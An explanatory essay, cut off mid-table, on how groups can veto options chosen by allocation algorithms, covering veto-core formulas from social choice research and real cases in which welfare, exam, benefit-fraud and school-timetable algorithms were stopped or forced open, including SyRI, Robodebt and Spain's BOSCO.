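For m options and n people, *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) gives the number of options that a group of s people can exclude as

⌈m × s ÷ n⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. With ten options and 100 people, a group of 20 can exclude one option and a group of 21 can exclude two. The options that no group can exclude form the *proportional veto core*. Researchers have applied it to siting wind farms and managing spent nuclear fuel, as *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) notes.

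Moulin's core uses only people's rankings, so its result is the same whether someone finds her last choice slightly worse than the others or completely unacceptable. Suppose three people are choosing among plans A, B, C and D. One ranks A last, another B and the third C. Each ranks D second to last and would accept only her top two plans. Each person can exclude one plan, so together they exclude A, B and C, each of which two of them would accept, and are left with D, which none of them would accept.

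### Three reasons to block an option

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, give an example of this kind and adapt Moulin's idea to deal with unacceptable options. They ask which options a society can consent to, and leave the choice among those to a later step. Each person reports how good every option would be for her and the minimum she would accept. She approves the options that reach this threshold and rejects the others. The society may then consent to all, some or none of the options.

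Dong and colleagues describe three reasons for blocking an option:

- Too few people approve it.
- It does disproportionate harm to a cohesive minority.
- A clearly better option exists, for example one that everybody approves.

An approval threshold deals with the first problem. If the threshold is a half, society consents to every option that at least half of the people approve. Dong and colleagues prove that, under a few basic conditions, thresholds are the only way to judge each option without considering the others. But a threshold depends only on how many people approve. If 20 people in 100 reject a kidney rule, the result is the same whether they mildly dislike it for 20 unrelated reasons or all rank it last because it would end their chance of a transplant.

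To protect the second group, Dong and colleagues define the *disapproval veto core*. Take a group S and an option c, and let B be the share of all the options that every member of S prefers to c. The group can block c if none of its members approves c and

B > 1 − (people in S ÷ everyone)

The disapproval veto core consists of the options that no group can block. A larger group has more power because it can block an option by preferring a smaller share of the others to it. Nobody can help block an option they approve of. Dong and colleagues prove that any method that protects a polarised minority in proportion to its size, and meets a few other conditions, must block at least as much as this one.

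The disapproval veto core can still contain options that hardly anyone approves. It always contains at least one option, even if all 100 people reject everything on the list. Dong and colleagues therefore propose the *approval-weighted veto core*, which compares the group with the people who approve the option instead of with everyone:

B > 1 − (people in S ÷ people who approve c)

Society doesn't consent to an option that nobody approves, and an option with few supporters is easier to block. No option can survive if more than half of the people reject it, because those people (S) would outnumber its supporters and make the right-hand side negative.

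### Twenty people against ten plans

Suppose a state asks 100 people about ten life plans, each of which would distribute life courses differently. Twenty people reject all ten and rank them identically, and the other 80 approve all ten. The table shows which plans the 20 can block. It includes a version of the disapproval veto core that doubles each person's power, with the condition B > 1 − 2 × (people in S ÷ everyone).

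| The 20's ranking of the plan | Share of plans they prefer to it | Disapproval veto core: more than 1 − 20/100 = 0.80? | Approval-weighted: more than 1 − 20/80 = 0.75? | Doubled: more than 1 − 40/100 = 0.60? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second worst | 0.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third worst | 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| Fourth worst | 0.6 | No | No | No |
| The other six | 0.5 or less | No | No | No |
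| **Plans blocked** | | **1** | **2** | **3** |

With a majority threshold the 20 can't block any of the plans, because each has 80 per cent approval.

Dong and colleagues also explain the disapproval veto core as a game with budgets. Suppose excluding a plan costs 10 cents and each person has slightly less than a cent. Together, the 20 people have slightly less than 20 cents, enough to exclude one plan but not two. Doubling the budgets gives them slightly less than 40 cents, enough for three. Under the approval-weighted version, the group can spend 25 cents against a plan that 80 people approve, enough for two.

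The three methods differ most for large minorities. These are the shares of a long list that a group can exclude if everyone else approves everything:

| Group, out of 100 people | Disapproval veto core | Approval-weighted | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 45 | 45% | 82% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

A group of s people out of n has a veto power of s/n under proportional weighting, s/(n − s) under approval weighting, and 2s/n under doubling. Approval weighting and doubling both guarantee that every surviving option is approved by at least half of the people. Dong and colleagues prefer approval weighting because it gives small groups only slightly more than their proportional share, while doubling gives them twice that share.

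Approval weighting also avoids an odd result. Suppose 21 of the 100 people, instead of 20, reject all ten plans. Under the disapproval veto core they can block their second-worst plan, because 0.8 is more than 0.79. Five newcomers then arrive who also reject all ten plans but rank that one first. The original group is now 21 people out of 105, exactly a fifth, and can no longer block the plan. More people reject the plan than before, yet society now consents to it. Under approval weighting the newcomers make no difference, because the number who approve the plan is still 79.

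None of these methods lets the 20 block all ten plans, which is what they most want. Even the doubled version leaves seven plans they find unacceptable. That limit is reasonable if the state has to adopt something, but it offers little to people who object to any algorithm choosing life courses. The agency could add "no algorithm" as an eleventh option, but the 80 might use their own veto power to block it unless they also approved of it.

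### When a better option exists

The last reason for blocking an option requires comparing plans in pairs. Dong and colleagues count the people who approve plan X and reject plan Y, and add those who reject both but prefer X. They make the same count for Y. X beats or ties with Y if its total is at least as high. The *disapproval Smith set* contains the plans that beat or tie with every other plan, directly or through a chain of such comparisons. If any plans have everybody's approval, only those plans remain.

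The example of the 20 and the 80 shows how much this can change. The 80 approve all ten plans, so their rankings don't count when any two plans are compared. The 20 reject every plan, so their rankings decide every comparison. Only the plan the 20 dislike least remains, even if all of the 80 think it is the worst.

One defence of this result is that the 80 have said they can live with any of the plans, while the 20 can't, so it seems considerate to choose the one the 20 mind least. But "acceptable" covers a wide range. If the 20's favourite plan gives each of the 80 five fewer healthy years than the next plan, the 80 may wish they had set higher thresholds.

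### Tests on five datasets

Dong and colleagues tested several methods on five datasets. To measure minority protection, they asked how large a veto budget a group would need to block each option a method accepted. If a group could have blocked an accepted option with less than the standard budget, the method had failed to protect a minority.

| Dataset | Cases | Cases where a majority threshold failed a minority | Cases where the disapproval veto core kept an option that most people rejected |
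|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers to ethical questions | 319 | 50 | 52 |
| Computer-generated elections | 600 | 115 | 347 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney recipients | 60 | 37 | 60 |
| Policies for self-driving cars | 60 | 0 | 60 |

The approval-weighted core had no failures in either column. This is true by construction, so the tests aren't independent evidence that it is the right method. They do show that the other methods fail often, and not only in contrived examples. A rule that accepted an option if the average benefit reached the average threshold also did badly, failing a minority in 27 of the 60 kidney cases.

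Approval weighting doesn't remove options just because better ones exist. In 132 of the 175 cases about AI answers where everyone approved at least one answer, the approval-weighted core also accepted less popular answers. Dong and colleagues solved this by applying the disapproval Smith set to the remaining options. This combination had no failures of any of the three kinds, though on the kidney data it often left only about one option in 100.

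The datasets don't all measure consent. In the data on AI answers, called CoVal, people ranked four answers and could flag any of them as unacceptable. Dong and colleagues counted every answer without a flag as approved, so someone who skipped the optional question appeared to accept everything. In the self-driving data, from Moral Machine, each of the 137 countries is a single voter, which leaves out minorities within a country. In the political data, many voters ranked only their favourites. To protect minorities, Dong and colleagues recommend also asking people which options they like least.

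The 37 failures in the kidney data need careful interpretation, because blocking an option in this test means ruling out a type of patient. The 301 voters were real people whose weights came from a survey in *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). But the options were computer-generated kidney recipients with random values for eight features, including how much they drank before diagnosis and how many violent crimes they had committed. Dong and colleagues assumed that a voter approved a recipient whenever the voter's weights gave that recipient a positive score. The test shows how cohesive minorities can form when people disagree about who should get a kidney, but the people most in need of protection might be the patients whom a minority wants to exclude.

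Keswani and colleagues also found that people's answers weren't stable. They asked members of the public to choose between pairs of imaginary patients in up to five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that came up repeatedly. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved difficult trade-offs.

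Changes of this size could affect what a group can block. If four of the 20 objectors to the life plans decided they could accept them all, the remaining 16 could block only one plan instead of two under approval weighting. Keswani and colleagues point out that some changes of mind come from reflection and others from tiredness, and that records of people's choices can't reliably separate the two. An agency could ask people to confirm an objection a few days later and explain it. This would filter out some accidental vetoes but put an extra burden on people who are already ill or homeless.

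### Who benefits from a formula?

Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views truthfully, but under their methods people can sometimes gain by exaggerating. Suppose the 20 objectors find only the worst plan unacceptable. Under approval weighting, they can block that plan by answering honestly, and they can also block the second-worst plan by pretending to reject it. They can't go much further, because a group of 20 can never block more than a quarter of the list while the other 80 approve everything. But the 80 can exaggerate too, and a plan fails once more than half of the people claim to reject it. If everyone exaggerates their objections, society may not consent to any plan.

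*Computing the proportional veto core* reports that under Moulin's and Mueller's voting by veto, equally sophisticated voters can be expected to reach the same outcome as honest ones, even though honesty may not be every voter's best strategy. This is reassuring, but someone who can't afford advice about tactics may be less sophisticated than other voters.

Whoever chooses the list of options can also weaken a veto. A group can block only a share of the options, so an organiser can protect a harsh plan by adding near-copies of it. Suppose the worst of the ten life plans would leave the 20 without healthcare, and the state adds nine slightly different versions of it. Ten of the 19 plans are now harsh. Under approval weighting, the 20 can block four plans, so six harsh ones remain.

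An agency could avoid this by putting every possible rule on the list. Allegheny's four weights, for example, can take any values that add up to 100 per cent, so its list would be infinite. The definitions still work for an infinite list if shares are measured by volume, but Dong and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to calculate the whole veto core for one.

The organiser also has to decide how many votes each group gets. If one adult in 500 is waiting for supportive housing and the whole county votes, the people waiting could block an option only if there were about 500 to choose from. In a citizens' assembly of 100 with ten seats reserved for people who have been homeless, those ten could block their least favourite of ten sets of weights under approval weighting, but couldn't block any under the disapproval veto core. Proportional veto power depends on a group's size, not on how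 much its members have at stake, so reserved seats may matter more than the choice between the two formulas.

*k-Approval Veto* (2025) describes another way to adjust the balance between majorities and minorities, using a family of voting rules in which changing a single number shifts power from the majority towards minorities. Choosing that number is a value judgement, as is choosing the weights in a housing score or deciding to double everyone's veto budget.

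A cohesive minority isn't always vulnerable. If Aipotue's central islanders make up a fifth of the population and reject every redistributive plan, approval weighting lets them remove up to a quarter of the list, and they would choose the plans that cost them most. The formulas treat them exactly like 20 people who would lose their healthcare. But they do make it possible to identify which group blocked a plan, which Dong and colleagues require so that someone is accountable for every exclusion. The state could then ask the islanders for a reason that someone could accept without knowing where she would live. If their only reason was that they would lose some of the wealth their neighbours on the outer islands had always let them have, the state would have grounds to put the plan back on the list.

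## Who has stopped an allocation algorithm, and by what means?

In the best-known cases where people have stopped an allocation algorithm, opponents sued, advised a city council, protested outside a ministry or packed public meetings about a school timetable. Nobody calculated a veto core in these cases, and although some opponents had a legal right to stop the system, most had to persuade or embarrass someone who did.

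### Individuals who refuse an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, is the closest thing to a personal veto in European law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would cover an automatic refusal of housing benefit, but probably not an automatic reminder to renew it.

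The right has three exceptions. An organisation may decide automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. The exception for decisions authorised by law matters most for organs, housing and benefits, because it lets a parliament remove the individual's veto by passing a law.

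The word "solely" also leaves a gap, since an agency might escape the rule by having a clerk sign whatever the software recommends. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, narrowed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes as the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22. A lender had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court ruled against SCHUFA. As Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, a credit agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score, provided that lenders rely heavily on it.

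Suppose clerks at two housing agencies sign every decision, but depart from the score in 1 case out of 100 at the first agency and 30 out of 100 at the second. After the SCHUFA ruling, the first agency would struggle to claim that its clerks make the decisions. The low rate doesn't prove that they merely follow the score, since a careful clerk might check 100 scores and agree with 99, but the agency would have to show that its clerks do check. Allegheny County is outside the EU, but the same question would arise about its coordinators, who refer people from the top of a ranked list.

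The German court referred OQ's case in October 2021 and got its answer 26 months later, which would be a long wait for someone who needs a home. An applicant who wins under Article 22 may also get only a human decision in their own case, while the agency can keep using the same weights to score everyone else.

The right in Article 22 is now under negotiation. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it in the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. One change would let an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would affect a bank's customers more than people waiting for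 public housing, who usually have no contract yet. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise between member states had dropped the changes that would weaken Article 22, though the draft doesn't bind the European Parliament or the final negotiations.

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has already loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most solely automated decisions if people can get information about them, respond and ask for human review. It keeps the tighter restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

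### Benefit recipients who could only advise

Amsterdam gave a group of affected people a say before using its software on live cases. The model, Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch), was meant to help the city decide which applications for social assistance its staff should investigate. It used 15 data points and was trained on historical data, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. An employee checked the applications it flagged.

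openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, describes what happened next. At the end of 2021 the developers presented the model to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised Amsterdam on work and benefits. They explained the data, the variables and their bias analysis, and answered questions. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop.

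The council's members thought it was discriminatory to treat a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find irregularities in a small percentage of applications. They also worried that the city was using algorithms on its residents without democratic control. The developers removed variables that might discriminate and took more care over personal data, but continued the project. Because the council could only advise, it was able to change the model but not to stop the pilot, which ran on real applications from April to August 2023.

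The results are disputed. The city found in its evaluation that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old way of working and wrongly flagged fewer people, but it couldn't determine whether the model discriminated. Journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data about its results. In a story republished by the Pulitzer Center, they reported that the city found in its pilot that the system was still not fair and effective. Some biases remained in the pilot, including bias against women, according to a project summary from the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

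A pilot can easily be too small to show whether a model treats men and women equally. Suppose a model wrongly flags 40 of 200 women (20 per cent) and 28 of 200 men (14 per cent). The gap is 6 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 7, so the model might wrongly flag men and women at the same rate, or women twice as often.

In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher at the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences who had followed the project at the developers' request, recommended ending it. He argued that the model carried an inevitable risk of automating unequal treatment, and that nobody had shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. He also questioned whether a city should try out AI on people as vulnerable as welfare applicants. The same month, Alderman Groot Wassink stopped development because the city couldn't be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The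 city council agreed the following April, after a technical session on the model.

The city did what the benefit recipients had recommended, but 20 months later and only after an expert and an alderman had reached similar conclusions. By then the Participatieraad was also nearing its end, and it ceased to exist as of 2024.

Certainty is also a very demanding standard, which few human caseworkers could meet. Smart Check was meant partly to reduce bias compared with the existing process, and applicants went back to that process when the pilot ended. De Zwart could fairly reply that a biased model affects everybody's cases, while a biased caseworker affects only her own. But a city can test a model on thousands of applications and correct it, which is much harder to do with a caseworker's habits.

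Amsterdam could debate bias in its model only because it had looked for it. Rotterdam told journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. A rule that stops an algorithm when tests find discrimination therefore gives agencies a reason not to test, unless the law also requires testing.

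Warnings don't always stop an algorithm. The Dutch agency that houses asylum seekers, COA, uses an algorithm called GeoMatch to help place recognised refugees in municipalities. Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country* describes confidential documents, including a report that warned of a high risk of discrimination because some variables clearly related to ethnicity. COA went ahead with its pilot despite the warning.

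### A court that could not see the risk model

Dutch courts have stronger powers than an advisory council, and in 2020 one of them used these powers against the national government over SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*). SyRI combined records from several agencies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. It produced a "risk report" that marked someone as worth investigating, but it didn't cut anyone's payments by itself. The agencies could use the report for up to 20 months.

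The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes the model as far as the government would explain it. Each risk indicator was worth a number of points, and less probable indicators were worth more. One warning sign might be that a person claimed social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance as half of a married couple. If the total reached a cut-off, the software reported a potential hit, which analysts reviewed.

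The government refused to reveal the indicators or the model, even to the judges, saying that people could then adjust their behaviour. It also didn't have to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report about them. The law allowed 17 categories of data, and the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them.

Four civil society groups, the national council for benefit clients and two writers took the state to court in March 2018, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. The case shows how hard it can be for affected people to use a judicial veto. The court dismissed the client council's claims because the council, which had a statutory role in representing people on benefits, wasn't a legal person. It dismissed the writers' claims because they hadn't shown a concrete connection between their own lives and SyRI's data. Since the agencies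 didn't notify people, hardly anyone could have shown one. The groups that remained had broader missions, such as privacy and human rights.

In February 2020, after 22 months, the court ruled for those groups. It accepted that the state could legitimately use new technology to fight fraud. But it held that the SyRI rules violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because outsiders couldn't verify how the model selected people and no independent body reviewed projects in advance. The state had confirmed that it used SyRI only in "problem districts". The judges saw a risk that the model would link fraud to low income or a migration background, and without access to the model they couldn't tell whether the safeguards were sufficient.

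The judges didn't find that SyRI had actually discriminated, but as in Amsterdam, doubt counted against the software. They left open whether SyRI broke the GDPR's Article 22 ban on automated decisions, though they found that a risk report significantly affected the person it named. After the SCHUFA ruling, the state would have more trouble arguing that a report is only a first step.

In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) welcome the result but worry about this emphasis on transparency. Knowing how a model works is only a precondition for asking whether the state should use it on these people at all. If secrecy is the main fault, a government could publish its indicators, add an independent reviewer and keep searching poor neighbourhoods. They also point out that human rights law rarely lets a court question the policy behind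 a system, beyond checking that its aim is legitimate.

Later events partly support them. The Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory* reports that the government decided not to appeal but said it would keep exploring risk models in social security, and that many municipal councils began to question similar local systems. Privacy First, one of the claimants, says that several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

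Soon after the judgment, the government proposed a broader law on sharing data between agencies, which critics called "Super SyRI". It took effect on 1 March 2025 for four existing partnerships on matters such as organised crime, money laundering and complex care cases, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). It doesn't specifically target welfare fraud, although Appelman and colleagues noted that the 2021 draft let ministers add other partnerships by decree, including in welfare. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reports that FNV and the client council opposed the law, and that people now receive a notice when the partnerships exchange their data, which SyRI never offered. The lawsuit ended SyRI and probably improved the law that followed, but it didn't end data sharing between agencies.

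### Robodebt and the cost of a late veto

While SyRI only chose whom to investigate, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began on a large scale in 2016, told people that they owed the government money. Its software compared the fortnightly income that welfare recipients had reported with annual figures from the tax office. If someone didn't explain a mismatch, the software divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight.

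An example with invented benefit rules shows how that goes wrong. The benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$400. A student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and claims the full benefit. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$2,000 in each of the other 13. The software averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight and calculates that she should have received only A$200 in each fortnight she claimed. It sends her a debt of A$3,900, although she was entitled to all the money she received.

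The method was most likely to fail for people with irregular work, which is common among people who move on and off benefits. It also put the burden of proof on them, and many no longer had payslips from several years earlier.

Individuals won cases, but their wins didn't extend to other recipients. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that an average income didn't prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and other recipients couldn't easily cite his ruling because the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. Victoria Legal Aid later brought a test case for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton. The government reduced her debt to zero before the Federal Court could rule on the method, which left it free to pursue the other debts.

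A second test case, for Deanna Amato, succeeded. In November 2019, more than three years after the large-scale launch, the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement and found that the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. In its July 2023 report, a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from families who linked relatives' suicides to the debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

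The commission had strong powers to compel evidence, and it showed that officials had received legal warnings before the scheme began. But it started two years after the scheme had ended, so it could only explain why nobody else had vetoed the scheme.

### Ministers under public pressure

England abandoned its exam-grading algorithm after four days. In March 2020 the government cancelled school exams because of COVID-19. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to keep the national spread of grades similar to that of previous years. Teachers predicted a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual knew the predictions were generous overall, so its model relied mainly on the rankings and each school's past results.

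Suppose a school enters 30 pupils for biology, and about one in ten of its biology pupils got an A in recent years. The model would give an A to roughly the top three, with some adjustment if this year's pupils had done better in earlier exams. If teachers had predicted ten As, seven pupils would probably drop a grade. An outstanding pupil at a school with a weak record could lose the most, because nobody there had recently earned the grade she deserved.

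For very small groups, Ofqual used the teachers' predictions instead, because there were too few past results to rely on. The choice made statistical sense, but private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their pupils were more likely to keep generous predictions. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at state comprehensives.

Pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39.1 per cent of teachers' grades, about 280,000, and 3.5 per cent by at least two grades. It had raised 2.2 per cent. Teenagers protested outside the Department for Education, lawyers prepared challenges, and members of the governing party complained about results in their constituencies. The Scottish government had abandoned a similar system on 11 August. On 17 August Williamson and Ofqual gave in and let pupils have the higher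 of the teacher's grade and the calculated one.

Boris Johnson, then the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", but the software had done roughly what his own minister asked, which was to protect the value of grades across the country. The government abandoned that objective once pupils could see how it had affected their own grades.

By the time of the reversal, universities had already turned down students who missed their offers, and the admissions service UCAS estimated that about 15,000 of them now met the conditions of their first choice. The reversal also raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* to about 38 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019 and 28 per cent under the model. Universities therefore had to find extra places or ask students to wait a year, which left more competition for the pupils who came next, who had no part in the protest.

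### Parents who rejected a timetable

In Boston, opponents stopped a new plan for school start times before it took effect. Each bus in the district serves several schools in turn. Three schools that each need ten buses require 30 if they all start at once, but ten may be enough if they start an hour apart. Moving one school to a better time may therefore mean moving another to a worse one.

The district wanted younger children to get home before dark and teenagers to start later, since research links very early starts to poor sleep. Researchers at MIT built software that searched for timetables that would meet these aims without greatly increasing transport costs. The timetable the district announced in December 2017 for the following school year would raise the share of high school pupils starting after 8 a.m. from 27 to 94 per cent and cut the share of elementary pupils finishing after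 4 p.m. from 33 to 15 per cent.

But the plan would have changed the hours of most schools, some by as much as two hours, and some young children would have started at about 7:15. Parents objected at crowded meetings and online. About two weeks after the announcement, the superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the plan, and schools kept their old timetable.

The pupils who would have gained had less influence. The new timetable would have given most teenagers more sleep. Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, argued in *Wired* the following year that the existing timetable favoured whiter and wealthier families and that the new one would have shared the good start times more evenly. Many of those who stood to benefit don't seem to have known it, but people losing a convenient time knew at once.

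The objectors weren't necessarily selfish. A child who starts at 7:15 finishes early in the afternoon, and a parent who works fixed shifts may have to pay for care or work fewer hours. The software could count the children who finished before 4 p.m., but it couldn't determine who would be at home to meet them. The district could have tried to phase in the changes or protect the families who would suffer most. Instead, the choice was between the whole plan and none of it, as often happens when people can block a plan but not amend it.

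### Speed, harm and the return of human judgement

The table leaves out SCHUFA, where the Court interpreted a right and didn't shut down a system.

| System | Who ended it | Time from first challenge or launch | Harm before it stopped | What people got instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | An alderman, then the city council | 20 months after the benefit recipients' advice | Possible bias in a live pilot | The earlier process, run by caseworkers |
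| SyRI | A court | 22 months after the summons | Secret profiling in poor districts | Other risk models, and later a new data-sharing law |
| Robodebt | The government, facing defeat in court | More than three years after the large-scale launch | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people | Debts that needed better evidence of income |
| Exam grades | Ministers and the regulator | 4 days after the results | Lost university places, many later restored | Teachers' grades, or the model's if higher |
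| Boston start times | The school superintendent | About two weeks after the announcement | None from the new plan | The old timetable |

In the two fast cases, large numbers of people learned their results at the same moment and could compare them. An A-level pupil knew her teacher's opinion of her, had classmates in the same position and could see that September was close. Robodebt letters arrived one at a time, often to people who assumed they had made a mistake themselves, and the people SyRI profiled usually received no letter at all. The severity of the harm doesn't explain the difference in speed. Losing an A grade can change a life, but so can a false debt of several thousand dollars, and Robodebt lasted several hundred times longer than the exam results.

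People's ability to stop an algorithm also depends on organisation and money. Parents in Boston could put pressure on a superintendent who answered to local politicians. Welfare recipients needed Victoria Legal Aid, a trade union or a privacy group to act for them, and the Dutch court wouldn't hear the council that was supposed to represent them. Poor people can still benefit from a veto. Robodebt's victims were mostly poor and eventually won refunds, but only after the harm that Boston's parents had managed to avoid. A right to sue protects people who can find a lawyer and survive the wait. To protect everyone else, an agency would need to stop using an algorithm automatically at warning signs, such as tribunals overturning more than a set share of its decisions.

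Stopping the software affected fairness differently in each case. With Robodebt, it removed the fault, because the averaging rule was wrong and a person with payslips could do better. In Boston, it preserved whatever unfairness the old timetable contained. In England, it left the decision to teachers, whose predictions were more generous at some schools than at others, so a pupil with a strict teacher could get lower grades than an equally good pupil with a lenient one. That pupil might have had a better case against the new grades than against the old ones, but by then the other pupils had stopped protesting.

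Amsterdam is the hardest case to judge. Ending Smart Check may mean that caseworkers wrongly investigate more applicants than the model would have, as the city's evaluation implies. It may also have spared women from a bias that, according to the journalists, the developers had failed to remove. The alderman had to decide whether fewer mistakes overall would justify distributing them less equally, and a test of the model alone couldn't show how equally the caseworkers distributed theirs.

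## Can the people governed by the algorithm inspect it?

Pupils in England could see the exam model's effect on their grades, but the judges who stopped SyRI never saw its risk model. Agencies have some defensible reasons for refusing inspection, and courts have started to test them.

### Rawls's publicity condition

Rawls's *publicity condition* is that people should be able to know the terms they live under and the reasons for them. He wrote that because the state sometimes uses force to uphold its rules, "the grounds of its institutions should stand up to public scrutiny".

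*Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies the condition to software. Gabriel argues that major institutions now consist partly of software, so the principles that govern them also govern the software. He takes two tests from Rawls. The first is whether a practice helps preserve the conditions for meaningful consent, since market dealings alone would leave some people so poor that they had to accept whatever the rich offered. The second is whether it deeply affects people's chances in life. Gabriel thinks that AI systems used in areas such as welfare, public housing and credit now meet both tests.

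Whoever deploys such a system must therefore give a public reason for it, and a vendor's profits don't count as one. They must also test it beforehand and explain its performance in non-technical language, so that people can argue about it. Patient groups said the weight of each variable in the British liver score was still unclear after seven years. If they were right, the score failed this standard, even if it saved many lives. Allegheny comes closer to meeting it, because it publishes its weights and argues publicly for housing the people at greatest risk.

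Gabriel also wants people to be able to accept the reasons from some common point of view, despite their moral differences. This condition is more useful for ruling out secret reasons than for choosing between public reasons for different weights. One resident might give homelessness a third of the score and another might give it half, and if each finds the other's reasons acceptable, the condition doesn't determine which weight to use.

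### BOSCO and the case for secrecy

The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to check whether households qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Existing recipients had to reapply by the end of 2018. The Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE), which campaigns for governments to publish their code, reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) that about 1.5 million were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the previous scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria. The rules had become stricter and some people may not have applied, so these figures don't show that BOSCO made mistakes.

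Individual complaints were better evidence. Several rejected applicants contacted Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that investigates public bodies. One, a retired widow, had applied on the basis of her income. She qualified as a widowed pensioner even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically.

Civio asked for the source code. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code, and two courts agreed that the code should stay secret. Spain's Supreme Court overruled them in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (September 2025).

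The state had claimed copyright. The judges replied that copyright exists mainly to reward creators and let them recover their costs, whereas the state had itself created BOSCO to carry out a public duty and wasn't competing in a market.

The security objection was more serious. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre had warned that revealing source code makes any program's vulnerabilities more dangerous, and officials feared that attackers could use BOSCO to reach records of applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender violence. The judges acknowledged the risk but pointed out that it applies to every program, so if it were decisive, nobody could ever obtain source code. BOSCO's code contains no applicant data. The judges also thought that outside scrutiny could expose flaws early, and noted that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

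The state's lawyers also argued that BOSCO was only a tool, since courts could still review the decisions it led to. The Tribunal Supremo said the reasons for an automated decision lie in the parameters written into the code, so people need the code to check whether the program follows the law. It added that no independent authority supervised such programs.

The copyright objection would have been stronger if a private company had owned BOSCO. An agency buying software can avoid that problem by requiring disclosure in the contract. The judgment also lets the state attach conditions to access, such as a ban on distributing the code or a duty of confidentiality. A few specialists could then inspect BOSCO, and everyone else would have to rely on their findings. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues for the same transparency that applies to regulations,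 because an algorithm that settles decisions in advance does the same job as a regulation. That standard would rule out showing the code to one charity on condition that it stay secret, since regulations must be public.

The other common objection to disclosure is that people would game the algorithm, and the Dutch government relied on it to keep SyRI's indicators secret. Grace and Bamford (2020) say in *'AI Theory of Justice'* that the court was dismissive of this objection. They argue that a Rawlsian approach requires enough public information for people to challenge the state.

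The objection is stronger when applicants can change the data that determines their score. Nobody can fake a blood type to get a kidney. But a housing applicant who learns that emergency room visits raise her score might make visits she doesn't need, which would waste care and push other people down the list. Secrecy doesn't fully prevent this, because caseworkers who see hundreds of scores can work out what raises them and pass on advice. Applicants without an experienced caseworker lose the most from secrecy.

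### What an applicant can learn from each part

An agency can open one part of an algorithm, call it transparent and keep the rest closed. Suppose an applicant has scored 6 out of 10 on a housing score like Allegheny's:

| What the agency opens | What she can learn | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The fact of use | Software helped to rank her | What it measured |
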